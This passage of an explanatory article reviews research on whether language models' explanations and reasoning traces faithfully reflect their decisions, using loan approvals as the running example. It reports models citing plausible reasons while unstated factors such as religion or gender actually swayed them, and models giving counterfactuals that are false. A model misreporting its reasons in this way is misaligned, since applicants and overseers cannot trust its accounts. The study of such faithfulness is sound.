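With Ana's original formula, the two kinds of failure would look like this:

| Letter to Ana | Her score after the change | Problem |
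|---|---|---|
| "We would have approved an income of 200 and no debt" | 145 | True, but useless as advice |
| "We would have approved a debt of 19" | 41 | False |

The second letter is worse, because she could repay part of her debt and be refused again.

The models' counterfactuals seem to fail because the models have trouble predicting their own behaviour. Standard training does little to reward learning how they would answer in a separate conversation. Mayne and colleagues also tested two other explanations. Unstable predictions weren't the cause for Llama 3.3 70B, the model they checked. When they reworded the income task 50 times, 91.4 percent of its failed counterfactuals failed every time. Arithmetic wasn't the main problem either, since o3 made no mistakes in 1,000 tests of whether it could pick the nearest of four cases.

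*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, September 2026) reported better results, though on easier tasks and with older open models. Ten models with 1 to 72 billion parameters classified film reviews as positive or negative, or judged whether one sentence followed from another. Each model then edited the text to reverse its own answer, and the researchers had it classify the edited text.

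Larger models did much better. On film reviews, the smallest Llama model reversed its own answer 4 percent of the time and the largest 89 percent. Each doubling in size added about 12 percentage points. Larger models also made more of their edits in passages that people had marked as evidence for the answer.

These results are compatible with those of Mayne and colleagues. Changing "dull" to "engaging" would change almost any classifier's rating of a film, so a model can succeed without using any information specific to itself. Kalyvas and colleagues also measured how similar the edited text was to the original, but not whether a smaller edit would have been enough. Their high success rates most resemble Mayne and colleagues' first result, that models gave valid counterfactuals without finding the threshold.

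The wording of the request also affected the edits. When the model was asked to list the words behind its answer and then edit only those, its edits became smaller and closer to what people had marked. Kalyvas and colleagues write that this made the explanations less faithful, but their figures are more mixed. Averaged over all 20 combinations of model and task, these edits reversed the answer 63 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for a plain request. For the two largest Qwen models, however, the success rate fell on both tasks. The explanations therefore looked more reasonable to a human reader but were, at best, only slightly more accurate.

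A lender can avoid the problem by treating the model's counterfactual as a suggestion to test. It could put a debt of 15 into Ana's file, run the model ten times and send the letter only if the model approves her every time. It could also try 16, 17 and so on to find the highest debt at which the model still approves her.

### What reasoning traces add

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Since this text comes before the decision and can influence it, a reader might expect it to be more faithful than an explanation written afterwards. Freedman and Toni's results give some support to this. Averaged over their three themes, the stated factor matched the inferred driver this often:

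| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 70% | 78% |
| GPT-5-nano | 48% | 64% |
| Qwen3-14B | 60% | 69% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 56% | 44% |

Ministral is an exception, but it is hard to interpret because its two settings are separately trained versions. The regression also predicted the reasoning version's choices less well, which by itself lowers the match rate. Reasoning didn't help with counterfactuals, either. Mayne and colleagues read 30 of the traces in which DeepSeek-R1 70B looked for a minimal change to a house. The model calculated distances correctly but never checked whether the change would alter its own answer. Telling it to check raised validity only from 21 to 23 percent.

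A trace can also contain sound reasoning and still omit a factor. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, searched for such factors in hiring, loan and university admission decisions by seven models. Their software works in stages:

1. One language model reads a few application files and suggests factors that might matter, without seeing any decisions.
2. It writes two versions of each file that differ only in one of these factors.
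3. The model under test decides both versions and writes out its reasoning.
4. A statistical test checks whether one version does better overall.
5. Another model reads the reasoning wherever the decision changed, and checks whether it cites the factor as a reason.

The researchers counted a factor as unstated if the model cited it in no more than 30 percent of the pairs where the decision changed. In loan decisions, they found these:

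| Version that did better | Difference in approval rate | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Female applicant | 1.5 to 2.8 points | Five of the seven |
| Applicant proficient in English | 2.1 to 4.8 points | Gemma 3 12B and 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Formally written application | 3.3 to 4.4 points | Gemma 3 12B and 27B |
| Ethnic or religious minority | 2.0 to 6.0 points | Claude Sonnet 4, QwQ-32B |

In one pair of files, only a sentence about the applicant's religion differed. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one version and gave the debt-to-income ratio as the reason. It approved the other on the stated grounds that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Its reasoning did not mention religion in either case. Each explanation would look reasonable to the applicant who received it, and only someone who had both could see the inconsistency.

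Effects of this size don't show that any particular trace is false. If religion changes the approval rate by 3.7 points, it makes no difference to most applicants, and reasoning that leaves it out may be accurate for them. The rewritten files may also differ in more than the intended factor. A quality check removed 42 percent of the candidate factors for this reason, and some flawed ones may have passed. Still, when the researchers secretly instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour or penalise certain factors, the software found 85 percent of them.

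In loan decisions, QwQ-32B, which was trained to reason, had as many unstated factors as a comparable model without that training. Grok 4.1 Fast was the most open of the seven models about its reasons and often mentioned an applicant's likely ethnicity, sometimes to call it irrelevant. A model can call a factor irrelevant and still use it, so a lender shouldn't take such a disclaimer as proof that the factor had no effect.

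### Predicting newer models from their explanations

Researchers used to test a model's stated reasoning by planting a misleading hint in a question and checking whether the model's explanation mentioned it. Newer models follow such hints less often, so there are fewer cases to measure. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a simulation test, with language models in place of human readers. It covered 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

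The model under test judged a case, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted what it would say about a similar case that differed in one or two features, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

**gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)**

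The gain is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that an explanation achieves, so a rise from 70 to 80 percent is a gain of a third. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, every model's explanations raised accuracy, with gains between 11 and 37 percent. Reasoning traces led to the same conclusion as explanations written for users, and making the models reason for longer brought little further improvement. Among the leading commercial models, larger ones weren't clearly better.

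To test whether an explanation helps simply because it is sensible, whoever wrote it, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The original explanations did better for all five model families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9 percent with the model's own explanations and 31.7 percent with those of other models. The difference is evidence of some self-knowledge, but the other models' explanations still provided about nine tenths of the benefit.

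Averages also hide the 5 to 15 percent of explanations that were so misleading that all five predictors got the second case wrong. In one moral dilemma, a car could continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that it would not intervene when the same number of people would die either way. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

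Explanations helped least on moral dilemmas, where the average gain was 6 percent, and most on diabetes, where it was 43 percent. Some of the remaining error is unavoidable, because a model that answers inconsistently can't be fully predictable. For Qwen3-32B, even knowing its most likely answer to every question would have produced a gain of 78 percent, compared with 36 percent from its explanations.

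These results are compatible with the unstated factors that Arcuschin and colleagues found. Suppose a lender's model gives Ana's debt as its main reason for refusing her. That explanation can help predict most of the model's decisions even if it omits writing style, which changes four decisions in a hundred. The omission would barely affect the result of a simulation test, but a test that varies only the writing style would find it.

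None of the models in the simulation test had a clear reason to misreport how they decided. Mayne and colleagues leave open whether the results would hold for a model trying to hide its reasoning.
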